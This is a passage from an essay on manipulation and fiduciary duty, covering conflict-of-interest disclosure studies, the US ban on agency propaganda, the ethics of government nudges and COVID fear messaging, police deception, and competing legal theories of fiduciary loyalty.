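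Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16.50 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested about $20 when nobody knew of their incentive, and about $24 when they had to disclose it. The people estimating became more sceptical after a disclosure, but not by enough to offset the higher advice, so their estimates rose from about $17 to $18 and became less accurate. The disclosure meant to protect them benefited the advisers instead. In later experiments, the same researchers found signs that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning. Advisers may also exaggerate to offset the scepticism they expect.

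Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found another problem in six experiments, published in 2013 as *The Burden of Disclosure*. In the basic design, people chose between two lotteries after hearing from an adviser who gained if they took the worse one. When the adviser disclosed this, they trusted the recommendation less but felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing now looked like an accusation, and both sides knew it would cost the adviser money. The engineer might feel the same pressure. Before the broker mentions his $4,000, she can say that she prefers the cheaper fund. If she says so afterwards, it sounds as if she thinks he is corrupt.

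The pressure was weaker when someone else made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A leaflet that a client reads at home, with a few days to think afterwards, should therefore do less harm than a disclosure the adviser makes in person.

Other studies of disclosure are less discouraging. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*, a 2013 paper by Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters, reports that result from a similar experiment. In a 2014 paper, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to take on a conflict of interest, and many avoided it if they would have to disclose it. Sah later found that disclosure could reduce bias among advisers who had in mind a professional norm of putting clients first, which suggests that disclosure works better as a supplement to loyalty than as a substitute for it. When an American hospital system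 wrote to nearly 2,000 patients about their doctors' payments from industry, the patients learned from the letters but trusted their doctors no less and kept their appointments.

The perverse effects appear in some laboratory settings but not others, and students advising strangers about coins have no licence or reputation to lose. Evidence from a field study in India is harder to dismiss. Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar sent mystery clients to life insurance agents around the time the regulator began requiring disclosure of commissions on one type of policy. The agents responded by recommending other high-commission policies that did not require disclosure.

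Facciolo (2015) argues that the American debate should have focused on particular practices and the conflicts they create, rather than on who should be called a fiduciary. Britain's commission ban and the American ban on sales contests both fit this approach. They don't depend on brokers restraining themselves or customers being suspicious, but they cover only the practices that regulators have thought of.

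In July 2023 the SEC proposed a similar rule for brokers and advisers who use software to predict or steer what investors do, such as a trading app that learns which notifications make a particular customer trade more. A firm would have had to check whether such a tool put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's and, if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Disclosure would not have been enough, which made the proposal stricter than the rules for a human broker who earns a commission. Firms objected that the definition was broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with thirteen others, so the existing duties still apply to brokers and advisers who use these tools.

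## Is a government more tightly bound than a private persuader?

The Securities and Exchange Commission can punish a broker who improperly steers a saver, but no general law forbids the Commission or any other American agency from manipulating the public. Since the early 1950s, Congress has imposed a narrower limit through a one-sentence condition on agencies' yearly budgets, which bars them from spending the money on "publicity or propaganda purposes" within the United States unless Congress has authorised it.

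The condition doesn't define those words, so their meaning comes mostly from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO reads the ban as covering publicity that plays up an agency's importance, material that serves only a political party, and *covert propaganda*, meaning material that an agency writes or pays for without telling the audience. Agencies can still explain their policies, argue for them and answer critics.

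### Hiding the speaker

In 2003 the Department of Education hired Armstrong Williams, a conservative commentator with a weekly radio and television show, through a public relations firm to promote the No Child Left Behind Act, a school reform law from the year before. The contract required him to make advertisements, to "regularly comment" on the law, and to urge the producers of another programme to cover it. His company received $186,000, and its monthly reports listed 168 activities apart from the advertisements. One was a column, printed in 34 newspapers, that praised the law, the president and the education secretary but did not mention the contract.

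This was covert propaganda, according to GAO's *Department of Education--Contract to Obtain Services of Armstrong Williams* (2005), because the department had not made sure that audiences would learn who was behind the commentary. Williams had told the department that he would work for less than usual because he believed in the law, but his sincerity did not affect the finding. His audience may have got his honest opinion, but without knowing that the department was paying him, they couldn't judge how far to discount it.

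The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) broke the same rule in 2014, when it was proposing new protections for streams and wetlands. It used Thunderclap, a service that posted a single message from many people's social media accounts at once. On 29 September, 980 accounts posted a text that the EPA had written in the voice of a private citizen, beginning "Clean water is important to me". It may have reached 1.8 million people. The agency argued that the message mentioned the EPA and linked to its website. But GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015) points out that only the people who signed up knew who had written it, so to their friends it looked like a personal opinion.

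In another campaign for the same proposal, the EPA offered people ready-made tweets to post, and GAO had no objection because each tweet ended with the agency's Twitter name. An agency may therefore be as one-sided as it likes if it identifies itself, and it must do so only when it has arranged for someone else to deliver its message. The Pentagon once gave talking points, meetings and travel to retired officers who appeared on television as military analysts. GAO cleared this on the ground that the Pentagon had not engaged the officers to speak for it, though that distinction may not reassure viewers who took them for independent experts.

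Private persuaders face a similar rule on some subjects. If a toothpaste company had paid Williams to praise its product, the Federal Trade Commission would have expected him to disclose the payment. American broadcasters generally have to tell audiences who paid for a programme. The rules differ most for political opinion in print. A rich supporter of school reform could have paid Williams to write the same column, and usually only his editors' standards would have barred it.

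The ban is also weakly enforced. An agency that breaks it has spent money Congress never gave it and must report this to Congress and the president, but GAO can't punish anyone. When the Department of Education rejected the finding about Williams, GAO could only write back in 2006 that it stood by its conclusions. The EPA's administrator responded similarly, calling GAO's findings "alleged violations" in a letter to GAO's head (EPA, 2016). Agencies can also ask GAO for guidance on spending law, but *GAO data reveal the decline of ordinary appropriations law* (Pasachoff, Glass and colleagues, 2026) found that agencies have nearly stopped doing so. As of July 2026, they had made no formal requests under the second Trump administration.

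### Party messages under the government's own name

Covert propaganda rules don't cover a message that attacks the opposition but openly comes from the government. GAO's ban on purely partisan material should cover it, but GAO has found the ban very hard to apply. In 2000 the housing department, under a Democratic president, published a report on the "devastating impact" of budget cuts by a Republican Congress, and GAO accepted this as a legitimate defence of the department's policies. *The Federal Government is Emailing You Campaign Literature*, an article in the newsletter *Can We Still Govern?*, quotes GAO's handbook on spending law, where GAO acknowledges that it has never found an agency's information material to break the ban.

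The limits of the ban became clear when the federal government shut down in autumn 2025 because Congress had not agreed on funding. Castanet's *The blame game is on at federal agencies* reports that at least 10 of the 15 cabinet departments posted messages blaming Democrats or the "radical left". A group of senators pressed GAO to investigate, according to Capitol Releases.

The Department of Education went further and rewrote some employees' out-of-office emails to blame Democrats. In November 2025 a federal judge, Christopher Cooper, ruled that this violated the employees' right to free speech. He wrote that they had not signed up "to be a billboard for any given administration's partisan views" (WYSU, 2025). Political officials could still blame "whoever they wish" (JURIST, *Judge rules US Education Department violated workers’ rights with partisan shutdown emails*, 2025). The ruling protected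 civil servants who didn't want to send the message, but the people who received it, such as a parent writing about a student loan, had no part in the case.

In September 2026, the Office of Special Counsel, which polices political activity by federal employees, decided not to discipline agencies over the shutdown posts but warned them against "derogatory" messages, according to *Watchdog won't discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts* (Newhouse, 2026).

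The same month, weeks before the midterm elections, the government began running television advertisements promoting President Trump's priorities. One closely resembled a video he had promoted in his 2024 campaign, and another showed him while a choir sang "love me", according to CREW's *Trump’s taxpayer-funded propaganda ads violate multiple federal laws* (2026), a complaint by an anti-corruption group. The advertisements ended with the words "paid for by the U.S. government", so they weren't covert. The White House said they weren't political, because the president wasn't on the ballot and they didn't ask viewers to do anything. In October a federal judge in New York, Jennifer Rochon, ordered the administration to cancel any that remained, according to CBS News' *Trump administration ordered to cancel taxpayer-funded TV ads*. Her order was temporary, and Public Trust Tracker's *TV ad "Paid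 for by the U.S. Government" before the midterms* (2026) lists the case as still in litigation.

Germany has had a much stricter rule for decades. In 1977 its Federal Constitutional Court held that the federal government had violated the constitution by promoting its achievements in advertisements and brochures ahead of the 1976 election. The government may inform the public, but it may not spend public money to help the parties in office, and it must be especially restrained as an election approaches. In 2018 the court also ruled against Johanna Wanka, who as education minister had used her ministry's website to call for a "red card" for the AfD, a rival party. She could have said the same at a party rally, and a newspaper could have printed it.

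On party politics, a German minister is bound much more tightly than a private persuader, and an American agency has so far been bound only a little more tightly. But the German rule exists to give parties an equal chance, so even a calm, well-argued leaflet for the governing party would break it, and it doesn't cover a manipulative leaflet against drink-driving.

### Should officials steer choices at all?

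Critics of government persuasion often worry about officials who sign their messages and favour no party but still bypass people's judgement. One example is from 2011, when the British tax authority tested letters to people who had missed the payment deadline. The most effective letter told them, truthfully, that nine out of ten people paid on time and that they were in the very small minority who hadn't. Michael Hallsworth and colleagues later reported that it raised the share who paid within 23 days by about five percentage points compared with the standard letter.

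According to T. M. Wilkinson's 2013 article on nudging and manipulation, an official manipulates people by intentionally influencing them with a method that perverts the way they decide. A badly designed form that puts people off claiming a benefit doesn't manipulate them if nobody meant it to. The tax authority did mean its letter to influence people, so whether it manipulated them depends on how it did so. A reader who had supposed that everyone pays late has learned something relevant. Another may pay because the idea of standing out alarms her, although she has a good case for disputing the bill. The experiment counted payments, so it can't show how many readers of each sort there were. Wilkinson also thought that people can consent to being nudged, which would answer the objection that nudging infringes their autonomy, but nobody had asked these taxpayers for their consent.

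In a 2014 essay in the *New York Review of Books*, Jeremy Waldron raised a worry about nudges that applies even if each one is harmless. He disliked dividing people into a group that understands human weaknesses and a group whose weaknesses it manages. This reminded him of what Bernard Williams called "Government House utilitarianism", after colonial rulers who governed by a theory that they didn't share with the people they ruled. Waldron would rather have help in becoming a better chooser than have an official use his thoughtlessness, even for his own good. He also noted that officials have weaknesses of their own.

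Cass Sunstein, whose books Waldron was reviewing, had run the White House office that reviews federal regulations. He argues in part that many nudges do what Waldron wants, since reminders, warnings and calorie labels give people information they can use in deciding. He adds that people have limited time, and that a mistaken nudge does less damage than a mistaken ban because people can ignore a nudge.

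Automatic pension enrolment is a good test of this exchange. Since 2012 British employers have had to enrol most of their workers in a pension, and workers who don't want one can opt out. The argument that some influence is unavoidable is stronger here than it was for the surgeon, because some rule must apply to workers who never respond. But an employer can also require workers to choose. When an American company did so, the share of new employees who joined its savings plan was 28 percentage points higher than when they had to sign up unprompted. Requiring a choice would suit Waldron better, though it would still leave out some people whom automatic enrolment brings in.

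Andreas Schmidt's *The Power to Nudge* (2017) focuses on who controls the nudger. Schmidt takes seriously the objection that a government able to nudge can impose its will on people. He replies that it doesn't do so if its nudging is transparent and under democratic control, which he thinks ordinary institutions can achieve. He also points out that supermarkets and websites already steer us for their own profit, without asking anyone. If a democratic government can use nudges to counteract them, people who dislike being under somebody else's control may have reason to want more public nudging.

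Democratic control works well for pensions. Parliament debated automatic enrolment, the law requires employers to tell workers about it, and a later government could repeal it. It works less well for the tax letter, because legislators rarely vote on the wording of letters and a recipient who doesn't notice the technique won't complain to her representative. Democratic control of small nudges therefore depends heavily on auditors, journalists and officials who publish their experiments, as the tax researchers did. A majority could also vote for a nudge aimed at a minority that never wanted it.

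Sunstein has since moved some way towards the critics. In the article *Manipulation as Theft*, and then in a 2025 book on manipulation, he argued that people have a moral right not to be manipulated by officials or companies. He is more cautious about a legal right, because a general ban would be vague and too broad. He would start by prohibiting particular practices, especially those that take people's money or time without their real consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applies the right to nudges and to "sludge", meaning deliberate obstacles that discourage people from doing something, such as a benefits office making its form needlessly long to deter claims.

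His right does not hold governments to a higher standard than anyone else. The subscription service that hides its cancel button wrongs people in the same way as the benefits office with the long form. Anyone who thinks the benefits office does something worse needs a further reason, such as its power over claimants or the idea that a government is a fiduciary for its citizens.

### A test, and a frightening campaign

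In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Sunstein proposed a limit on public nudges, the *publicity principle*, which they borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this principle, a government should not adopt a policy that it could not or would not defend publicly to its citizens. A default for pensions passes this test easily, but they doubted that subliminal advertising could, even for a good cause.

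The British government's handling of COVID-19 is a harder test. On 22 March 2020, the day before the first lockdown, SPI-B, a group of behavioural scientists advising the government, produced a paper on how to get more people to keep their distance from each other. It said that many people still "do not feel sufficiently personally threatened", possibly because few people of their age were dying. It recommended raising the sense of threat among the complacent with "hard-hitting emotional messaging", while telling them how to reduce the danger. It also listed social disapproval of people who broke the rules as an option, but warned about scapegoating. In later posters, the government showed patients in oxygen masks and challenged viewers to look them in the eyes.

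In January 2021 Gary Sidley, a retired clinical psychologist, and more than forty other psychologists and therapists complained to the British Psychological Society that psychologists had helped the government use fear, shame and peer pressure on people who had not consented and often didn't realise it was happening. The society rejected the complaint, replying in substance that the public's fear had been broadly in proportion to the danger. Some of the advisers, including Stephen Reicher of SPI-B, argued instead that ministers had relied on fear far more than their scientists recommended.

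Suppose a minister had explained the posters in advance: "Many of you underestimate this disease, so we are going to show you what it does to people in intensive care." Someone who heard that could still find the poster a fair warning, as a smoker can with a scan of his own lungs. An appeal to fear doesn't have to involve a trick. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) makes this point about the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American election, which showed a small girl counting petals before a nuclear explosion. It's hard to find anything deceptive in the advertisement's appeal to fear, although people often cite it as a classic piece of manipulation.

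The problem is SPI-B's guess about why people felt safe. Six days earlier, Imperial College London had published estimates that about 3 in 10,000 infected people in their twenties would die, and about 1 in 20 of those in their seventies. Leaving aside the disease's lasting effects, which were unknown, a 25-year-old who felt little personal threat was roughly right. To pass the publicity test, a minister would have to tell him, "You are in little danger, but we want you to feel that you are in more, because you might infect your grandmother." He might then stay at home for her sake, but hardly out of fear for himself. So a campaign to make him afraid for himself fails the test, but a frank campaign about the risk to his grandmother passes it and might have worked as well. The SPI-B paper also recommended appeals to people's responsibility for others.

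It is not clear that British law held the government to this standard. The advertising code forbids advertisements that cause fear without a good reason, but it applies to charities and burglar alarm companies as well. The government did publish some of the advice it received, including the SPI-B paper, which it released in May 2020. By then the paper was several weeks old, and few of the people it described as complacent are likely to have read it.

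The test also has a weakness in the word "willing", because some officials are willing to defend almost anything. President Trump defended the 2026 advertisements in a social media post as "rather standard", before saying, amid the backlash, that he would pay for them from his political funds. A better test would be whether the people a policy is aimed at could hear the true explanation and still reasonably go along with it. That is harder to apply, because officials have to guess the answer, but they couldn't pass it just by being shameless.

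### What people accept, and what still works once they know

Officials can get some help with the guess from surveys. In 2016, Lucia Reisch and Sunstein reported the results of surveying representative samples in Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom. They found strong majority support for the sorts of nudge that democratic governments had adopted or were seriously considering, though support was markedly lower in Hungary and Denmark. In a later survey by the same researchers and Micha Kaiser, people who trusted public institutions were more likely to approve of nudges.

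Approval also depends on who does the nudging. David Tannenbaum, Craig Fox and Todd Rogers found in 2017 that Americans judged the same technique more favourably when the example came from a politician they supported or served a cause they liked. Practising policymakers showed the same bias. Magda Osman and colleagues found that British and American respondents trusted interventions more when scientists proposed them than when a government working group did. In experiments by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein in three countries, most participants accepted government nudges, but a substantial share would have preferred plain information. Some said they would refuse an option they would otherwise have chosen if the government promoted it.

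These studies show that many people hold governments to a special standard, at least governments they distrust, but not that the standard is right. Majority approval in a survey also doesn't mean that the person who receives the letter has consented, and someone who approves of a nudge when a researcher describes it may still dislike finding out that it has worked on her.

Officials have a reason to hide a nudge if announcing it stops it from working. Defaults seem to lose their effect this way less often than one might expect. George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people a hypothetical advance directive with an option already ticked, much like the forms in the hospital trials. They told some participants about the default before they chose and others afterwards, with a chance to change their answers. The default still had an effect in both groups. In a field experiment at Dutch railway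 station shops, Floor Kroese and colleagues moved healthier snacks next to the till, and their sales rose whether or not a sign explained the placement.

Defenders of public nudging can fairly take this as evidence that defaults don't depend on secrecy, but it is weaker evidence that defaults respect people's judgement. People who know about a nudge and still follow it may be happy to do so, or may find it hard to resist. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar also found that disclosure left default effects largely intact, but that the effects shrank when people first had to spell out their own preferences. This suggests that telling people about a default helps them less than making them think about what they want. The results also don't carry over to frightening posters or letters that shame late payers, since learning that someone chose a picture to scare you is quite likely to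 change how you see it.

### Police who lie

Governments aren't always bound more tightly than private persuaders, even when police question a suspect who is alone, frightened and often unable to leave. In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a confession could be used although the police had falsely told the suspect that his cousin had confessed. The judges treated the lie as one circumstance to consider in deciding whether he had spoken voluntarily. American police still routinely lie about the evidence they have, although several states, beginning with Illinois in 2021, have restricted such lies when the suspect is a child. English police have much less room. In *R v Mason* (1988), officers falsely told a suspect and his solicitor that they had found his fingerprint on a piece of glass from a firebomb, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the trial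 judge should have excluded the confession. German law bans deception in interrogation and excludes the resulting statement even if the suspect agrees to its use. The usual American defence is that the police owe the suspect no loyalty and that the lie may catch a murderer. Lawyers defend bluffing an opponent on similar grounds, but a suspect in a cell can't end the conversation the way an insurer on the telephone can.

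## Does the stricter duty rest on loyalty?

The defence that police owe a suspect no loyalty implies a general explanation of who faces strict rules. On this explanation, a solicitor may not trick or pressure her client because she owes him loyalty, and a car dealer has more latitude because he owes his customer none. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A fiduciary undertakes to act for another person.
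2. To make that possible, the other person gives her discretion over some of his affairs, and usually his confidence as well.
3. Someone who receives a thing for a purpose may use it only for that purpose.
4. Her influence over him comes with the position, so it is one of the things she has received.
5. She may therefore not use that influence for her own ends or anyone else's.

The argument from loyalty doesn't restrict the dealer, because he has undertaken nothing and been entrusted with nothing. It also doesn't explain every strict rule. For example, an American lawyer may not solicit business at an accident victim's bedside, even though the victim has entrusted nothing to the lawyer.

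### Whose power is it?

Paul Miller, a law professor at Notre Dame, argues that a fiduciary may use her power only for the beneficiary. By fiduciary power he means legal authority to make decisions that would normally fall to the owner, such as a trustee's authority to sell a house held for a child. He concludes that this power is an extension of the beneficiary's own ability to act, or of the ability of whoever set up the arrangement. Similarly, if you lend a neighbour your car to collect your prescription and he uses it to drive paying passengers around, he has taken something of yours, even if he returns the car undamaged with a full tank.

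This explains why a fiduciary can be liable when the beneficiary has lost nothing, and why diverting the power to a good cause is as disloyal as using it for oneself. It also covers parents, who have duties to their children even though they never signed anything.

Miller's account has a gap on manipulation, because he says that fiduciary power is authority and not mere influence. A trustee with authority to sell the house doesn't need to manipulate the child, since he can simply sell it. The people worth manipulating are mostly those who have kept the decision for themselves, such as a patient who has to sign a consent form or a client who has to accept a settlement. Laby (2008), in *The Fiduciary Obligation as the Adoption of Ends*, points out that courts in most American states did not treat stockbrokers as fiduciaries without some special circumstance, such as practical control of the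 account. Miller's account fits that pattern well, but under it a customer who makes her own decisions, and can therefore fall for a sales pitch, has no protection.

The gap can be narrowed. An adviser chooses which facts to look for, which options to mention and how much to emphasize each. Her client has hired her to make these choices and can't easily check them. Her influence therefore comes from work he has delegated to her, even though he has given her no authority to make the final decision. That is enough to support the fourth step of the argument in the case of advisers, although it stretches Miller's idea of power.

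### Taking on someone else's ends

Arthur Laby thinks that phrases such as "acting in the interest of another" are too loose, because they also describe many people who aren't fiduciaries. He argues that a fiduciary's basic duty is to adopt the other person's goals as her own. He takes the idea from Immanuel Kant, who distinguished *perfect* duties, which are narrow and mostly forbid things, from *imperfect* duties, which require a person to take up an aim but leave some freedom in how to pursue it. The fiduciary's duty is of the second kind. A lawyer can't tell from her duty alone whether to sue or settle, so she has to work that out from what the client wants.

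So a fiduciary has to find out what the other person's goals are. The surgeon who nudges two lung cancer patients with different hopes towards the same operation replaces one patient's goal with her own, although she gains nothing. On Laby's account, some well-meant steering is therefore wrong even though a ban on self-dealing would not cover it.

### Loyalty as a state of mind

Galoob and Leib (2018) argue in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* that someone can be disloyal while doing exactly what a loyal person would do, because loyalty depends partly on how a person thinks. A loyal fiduciary gives proper weight to the beneficiary when she deliberates, acts because of that deliberation, and has a commitment that would survive at least some changes of circumstance. Their example of someone who fails the last requirement is Littlefinger, the schemer in *Game of Thrones*, who may help an ally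 today but would abandon them for something better. He brokers a marriage between two great families and then helps murder the groom.

One of their legal examples is Elliot Friedman, an Alaskan lawyer in a case about a sunken ship. He held $81,000 of settlement money in a trust account while the plaintiffs argued over how to divide the whole settlement. Four days after the money arrived, he paid himself $15,000 from the account for fees and costs without the other plaintiffs' permission. He was right that his own client would end up with far more than he had advanced to it, and no client lost anything. The Alaska Supreme Court still found that he had breached his duty. The case clearly shows that disloyalty doesn't require harm, but it is weaker evidence about states of mind, because a loyal lawyer would have left the money alone.

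Their case of Mr Fassihi, the sales director of a small English software distributor, is closer to manipulation. When the managing director set out to renegotiate the contract with the company's main supplier in 1998, Fassihi urged him to drive a hard bargain. That may have been good advice, and an honest colleague could have given it in the same words. But Fassihi was secretly proposing to the supplier that he market its products himself, and was encouraging it to end the contract, which it did.

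This view also makes it easier to judge the broker who stood to earn $4,000 on the more expensive fund. Galoob and Leib don't need to know whether he misled the engineer on purpose, because his deliberation has probably gone wrong in either case. But a court can't see his deliberation. In *Bray v Ford* (1896), Lord Herschell gave this kind of difficulty, not morality, as the reason for banning conflicts of interest outright. Human nature being what it is, he said, there is a danger that a person in such a position will be swayed by interest rather than duty.

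### Is legal loyalty really loyalty?

Herschell's remark is a favourite of the writers Galoob and Leib call *amoralists*. Moralists, who like to quote Cardozo's judgment against Salmon, think the legal duty of loyalty is deeply connected to the loyalty we expect of friends and soldiers. Amoralists deny this. Some argue that the law should not require anyone to feel devotion, and others that lawyers, trustees and company directors owe such different duties that they have little or no loyalty in common.

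Another group reduces the duty to two bans, on unauthorised profits and on conflicts of interest. Someone who cares only about avoiding penalties can then tell what to avoid, and an honest fiduciary can take sensible risks without worrying that a judge will examine her devotion. But on this view, a doctor with no conflict and no hidden profit could manipulate a patient without breaching any fiduciary duty, and the patient would need some other kind of claim. That is roughly the position in Britain, where Nadine Montgomery won her case in negligence.

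Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, American scholars known for economic explanations of law, hold that fiduciary duties "have no moral footing" and are contract terms like any others. A client can't list in advance everything her lawyer should do, and can't easily tell afterwards whether the lawyer did it well. A court therefore fills in the terms both sides would have agreed to if bargaining had taken no time, effort or money, and the duty of loyalty is shorthand for those terms. A car buyer can take a test drive and compare prices, so he needs the seller's loyalty much less.

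This explains well why a client wants protection against manipulation. Almost any client would ask for it, and an honest lawyer would lose little by promising it, because her advice is worth more to a client who doesn't have to second-guess it.

Laby objects that the theory gets the boundaries wrong. Auditors' engagement letters say little about how to do the work, and shareholders can hardly supervise it, yet auditors are not fiduciaries of the companies they audit. Conversely, courts sometimes find a fiduciary duty between parties with a detailed contract. In 2005 New York's highest court let a company sue Goldman Sachs, the underwriter of its public offering, for allegedly underpricing the shares in return for payments from the buyers. The bank argued that the two had dealt at arm's length, but the court held that they could have formed a relationship of higher trust apart from the contract.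 A contract theorist could reply that the written contract covered the sale of the shares but not the advice about their price, so it still left a gap to fill.

*Jordan v Duff & Phelps* causes more trouble for the theory. An employee resigned and sold his shares back to the firm, which hadn't told him that a merger was on the way. Easterbrook, by then a federal judge, asked what the parties would have agreed and found that the firm had a duty to tell him. Judge Richard Posner, another leading advocate of economic analysis, asked the same question and dissented. Since the two disagreed about the imaginary bargain, it probably can't settle when silence is a breach.

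### What can a client sign away?

The theories differ most clearly over waiver. If fiduciary duties are ordinary contract terms, a client should be able to drop them like any others. Before offering partnership interests to the public in 2007, the investment firm Blackstone warned investors that its general partner would have no duty, "fiduciary or otherwise", when it made decisions at its own discretion. Delaware lets partnerships remove fiduciary duties, but not liability for a bad-faith breach of the promise of fair dealing implied in every contract. Easterbrook and Fischel themselves accept that company directors can't contract out of the duty of loyalty.

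Laby takes such limits as evidence that fiduciary duty has a core no agreement can remove. In American trust law, the person who creates a trust can allow the trustee to buy trust property for himself, but the trustee still breaches his duty if he acts in bad faith or unfairly. The federal statute on workplace pensions is stricter, voiding any clause that relieves a fiduciary of responsibility. On Laby's view, someone who was free to ignore the beneficiary's goals wouldn't be a fiduciary at all. Miller thinks a beneficiary can give up part of the protection, because the power is hers to give away, but he notes that courts usually refuse to enforce clauses that exclude fiduciary liability altogether.

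Most of these waivers concern conflicts of interest. A waiver of protection against manipulation raises a further problem. Suppose a client tells his lawyer, "I lose my temper in negotiations, so if I try to walk out over something stupid, lean on me." He knows what she will do and why, and he can call it off. Suppose instead that page nine of her standard terms allows the firm to "use persuasive techniques" when advising him. If he had agreed only to let her keep a commission, he could allow for it when weighing her advice. But once he has agreed to let her manipulate him, he may never learn whether the agreement still suits him, since most of what he knows about his case comes from her.

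So it should be harder for a client to waive protection against manipulation than protection against a conflict of interest. He can still choose to do without an adviser. If a bank makes clear that it is selling to him and not advising him, he can treat what it says as sales talk, and the contract theorists are right that this choice is his to make. But it makes little sense for him to keep relying on someone as an adviser while giving up the right to honest advice.

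### Manipulation by a loyal adviser

The people suspected of manipulation so far have mostly put their own interests first. Suppose instead that an adviser who charges a flat fee has a widowed client who wants to put his savings into his nephew's restaurant. He has often told her that he wants most of all to stay in his house, and she is sure he will lose it if he invests. He dismisses her arguments. So she schedules their next meeting for the anniversary of his wife's death, when she knows he will be too sad to argue, and reminds him, truthfully, how much his wife used to worry about money. He gives up the plan. The restaurant closes within a year, and he still has his house.

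She seems to pass every test of loyalty. She has taken nothing for herself or a third party, so she is loyal on Miller's account. She has adopted her client's goals in the order he ranked them, as Laby requires. She also thought only of him and acted on that, which should satisfy Galoob and Leib. But if the widower found out why she had chosen that date, he would have good reason to be angry, though disloyalty wouldn't be quite the right complaint. Galoob and Leib call Iago's lying and manipulation objectionable "in its own right", apart from his disloyalty, which suggests that a person could also lie and manipulate without being disloyal.

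A defender of the loyalty explanation could say that the widower also wanted to decide for himself. He probably did, but he had other goals too, and he may have cared more about the house. The adviser could then say that she had sacrificed one of his lesser goals for a greater one.

Miller also says that fiduciary authority extends only as far as the grant, and this gives a better answer. The widower asked his adviser for advice but kept the decision for himself. By choosing a day when he couldn't argue, she made the decision for him. The wrong still depends on what he entrusted to her, but it lies in exceeding her role, which even the most devoted adviser could do.

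One reason the adviser's duty is stricter than a stranger's is that he had told her about his wife and the house so that she could advise him. Another is that he came to the meeting expecting advice and had no reason to be on his guard. She used both to get round the judgement he had hired her to inform. A stranger selling the restaurant's lease would also have taken the decision away from him by wearing him down, but would have had neither advantage.

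The loyalty explanation therefore needs to include both candour and respect for the beneficiary's judgement on matters he has kept for himself. The adviser could have told him, "I think you will lose the house, and I'd be failing you if I didn't say so again," but she could hardly have told him why she had picked the date. Candour without respect for his judgement isn't enough, since she could also have announced that she would bring up his wife at every meeting until he gave in.

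Candour can sometimes be derived from loyalty. In Fassihi's case, the English Court of Appeal held in 2004 that his duty of loyalty as a director required him to tell the company about his own scheme. But that reasoning is about a director who hid a plan against his company, and the widower's adviser had no plan against the widower. Dina McLellan wasn't working against her patients either, and thought she was protecting them when she kept quiet about the risk. For lawyers and doctors, the law mostly adds candour separately, through the rules on communication and informed consent.

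The legal scholar Matthew Conaglen thinks that these extra duties come first, and that the loyalty rules exist to protect them by removing temptations to neglect them. On his theory, an adviser's main job is to advise honestly and well, and the ban on secret commissions helps her do it. Miller objects that this can't explain why courts punish disloyalty more severely than the breaches the loyalty rules are supposed to prevent. That is a fair objection to Conaglen's account of remedies, but his ordering of the duties makes sense for manipulation, because a manipulated client has a complaint even if the adviser faced no temptation.

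The extra requirements also fit a broader view of fiduciary law. Miller (2021) argues in *The Morality of Fiduciary Law* that it serves several values, including autonomy, trust, welfare and the care of dependants, and shouldn't be reduced to one. How much an adviser owes beyond loyalty depends on the beneficiary. A father who gets his four-year-old into her coat by pretending it is a spacesuit hasn't taken away a decision she was able to make. If he used a similar trick to choose his seventeen-year-old's university, she would have much the same complaint as the widower, however much her father loved her.

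### When loyalty is used against the loyal

A stricter duty can also make the person who owes it easier to manipulate. Keller (2018), in *Fiduciary Duties and Moral Blackmail*, points out that a fiduciary can come to share a special moral relationship with the person she serves, which brings obligations beyond those she took on. The beneficiary or an outsider can sometimes control how these obligations develop, and then force her to do something by making all her other options morally unacceptable. Keller calls this *moral blackmail*.

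Suppose a carer works until six for an old man who isn't safe alone. His daughter has promised to take over, but at five to six she texts that she isn't coming, for the third time this month. The carer stays, unpaid. The daughter hasn't lied. The carer isn't confused about anything, and she is right that she can't leave him. Moral blackmail like this is hard to explain on theories that manipulation always involves a trick or a mistake. The pressure account fits better, although most of the pressure comes from the carer's own conscience. Keller thinks that moral blackmail helps explain why fiduciaries find it hard to keep work and private life apart, how some employment negotiations go, and the injustice that results when women do most of the work in the caring professions.

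The daughter's tactic works only because the carer is loyal. So the more robust the commitment a role demands, the more an unscrupulous person can extract from whoever holds it. Fiduciary law is of little help, because the beneficiary owes the fiduciary no duty of loyalty in return. The carer needs an employer who will send a replacement at six, or a contract that makes the family pay for the extra hours. A lawyer can protect herself by withdrawing from a case, but under the ABA's rules she generally needs a good reason if her withdrawal would seriously harm the client, and a court can order her to stay. She is least able to withdraw on the night before a trial, so a client can save an unreasonable demand until then.

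## Does the stricter duty rest on power or public trust?

The carer who can't leave the old man is unusual, because the person who owes the duty is normally the stronger party. Some writers think this strength justifies the strict rules, whether or not the stronger party has undertaken to be loyal. On their view, a surgeon has to be more careful than a car dealer because the same trick does more damage when a surgeon uses it.

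### What power adds to a trick

Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit and the official tells her, "People who don't make a fuss usually hear from us sooner." She could ignore a shop assistant who said this about a refund, but she can't easily ignore the official. She doesn't know how the office orders its applications, so she can't tell whether he is right. She needs the money for next month's rent, which makes pressure harder to resist. No other office pays housing benefit, so the official doesn't face the usual check on a manipulative seller, which is that customers leave and warn their friends.

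The political theorist Robert Goodin supplied two parts of this explanation. According to Noggle, he defined manipulation in a 1980 book as a use of power that is deceptive and goes against what the target would otherwise have wanted. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Goodin argued that we owe special duties to clients, patients and friends because they are especially exposed to what we do, and not, as we usually suppose, because we took those duties on. He thought a stranger who is just as exposed has just as good a claim. This covers the accident victim in the hospital bed, whom the loyalty explanation left out.

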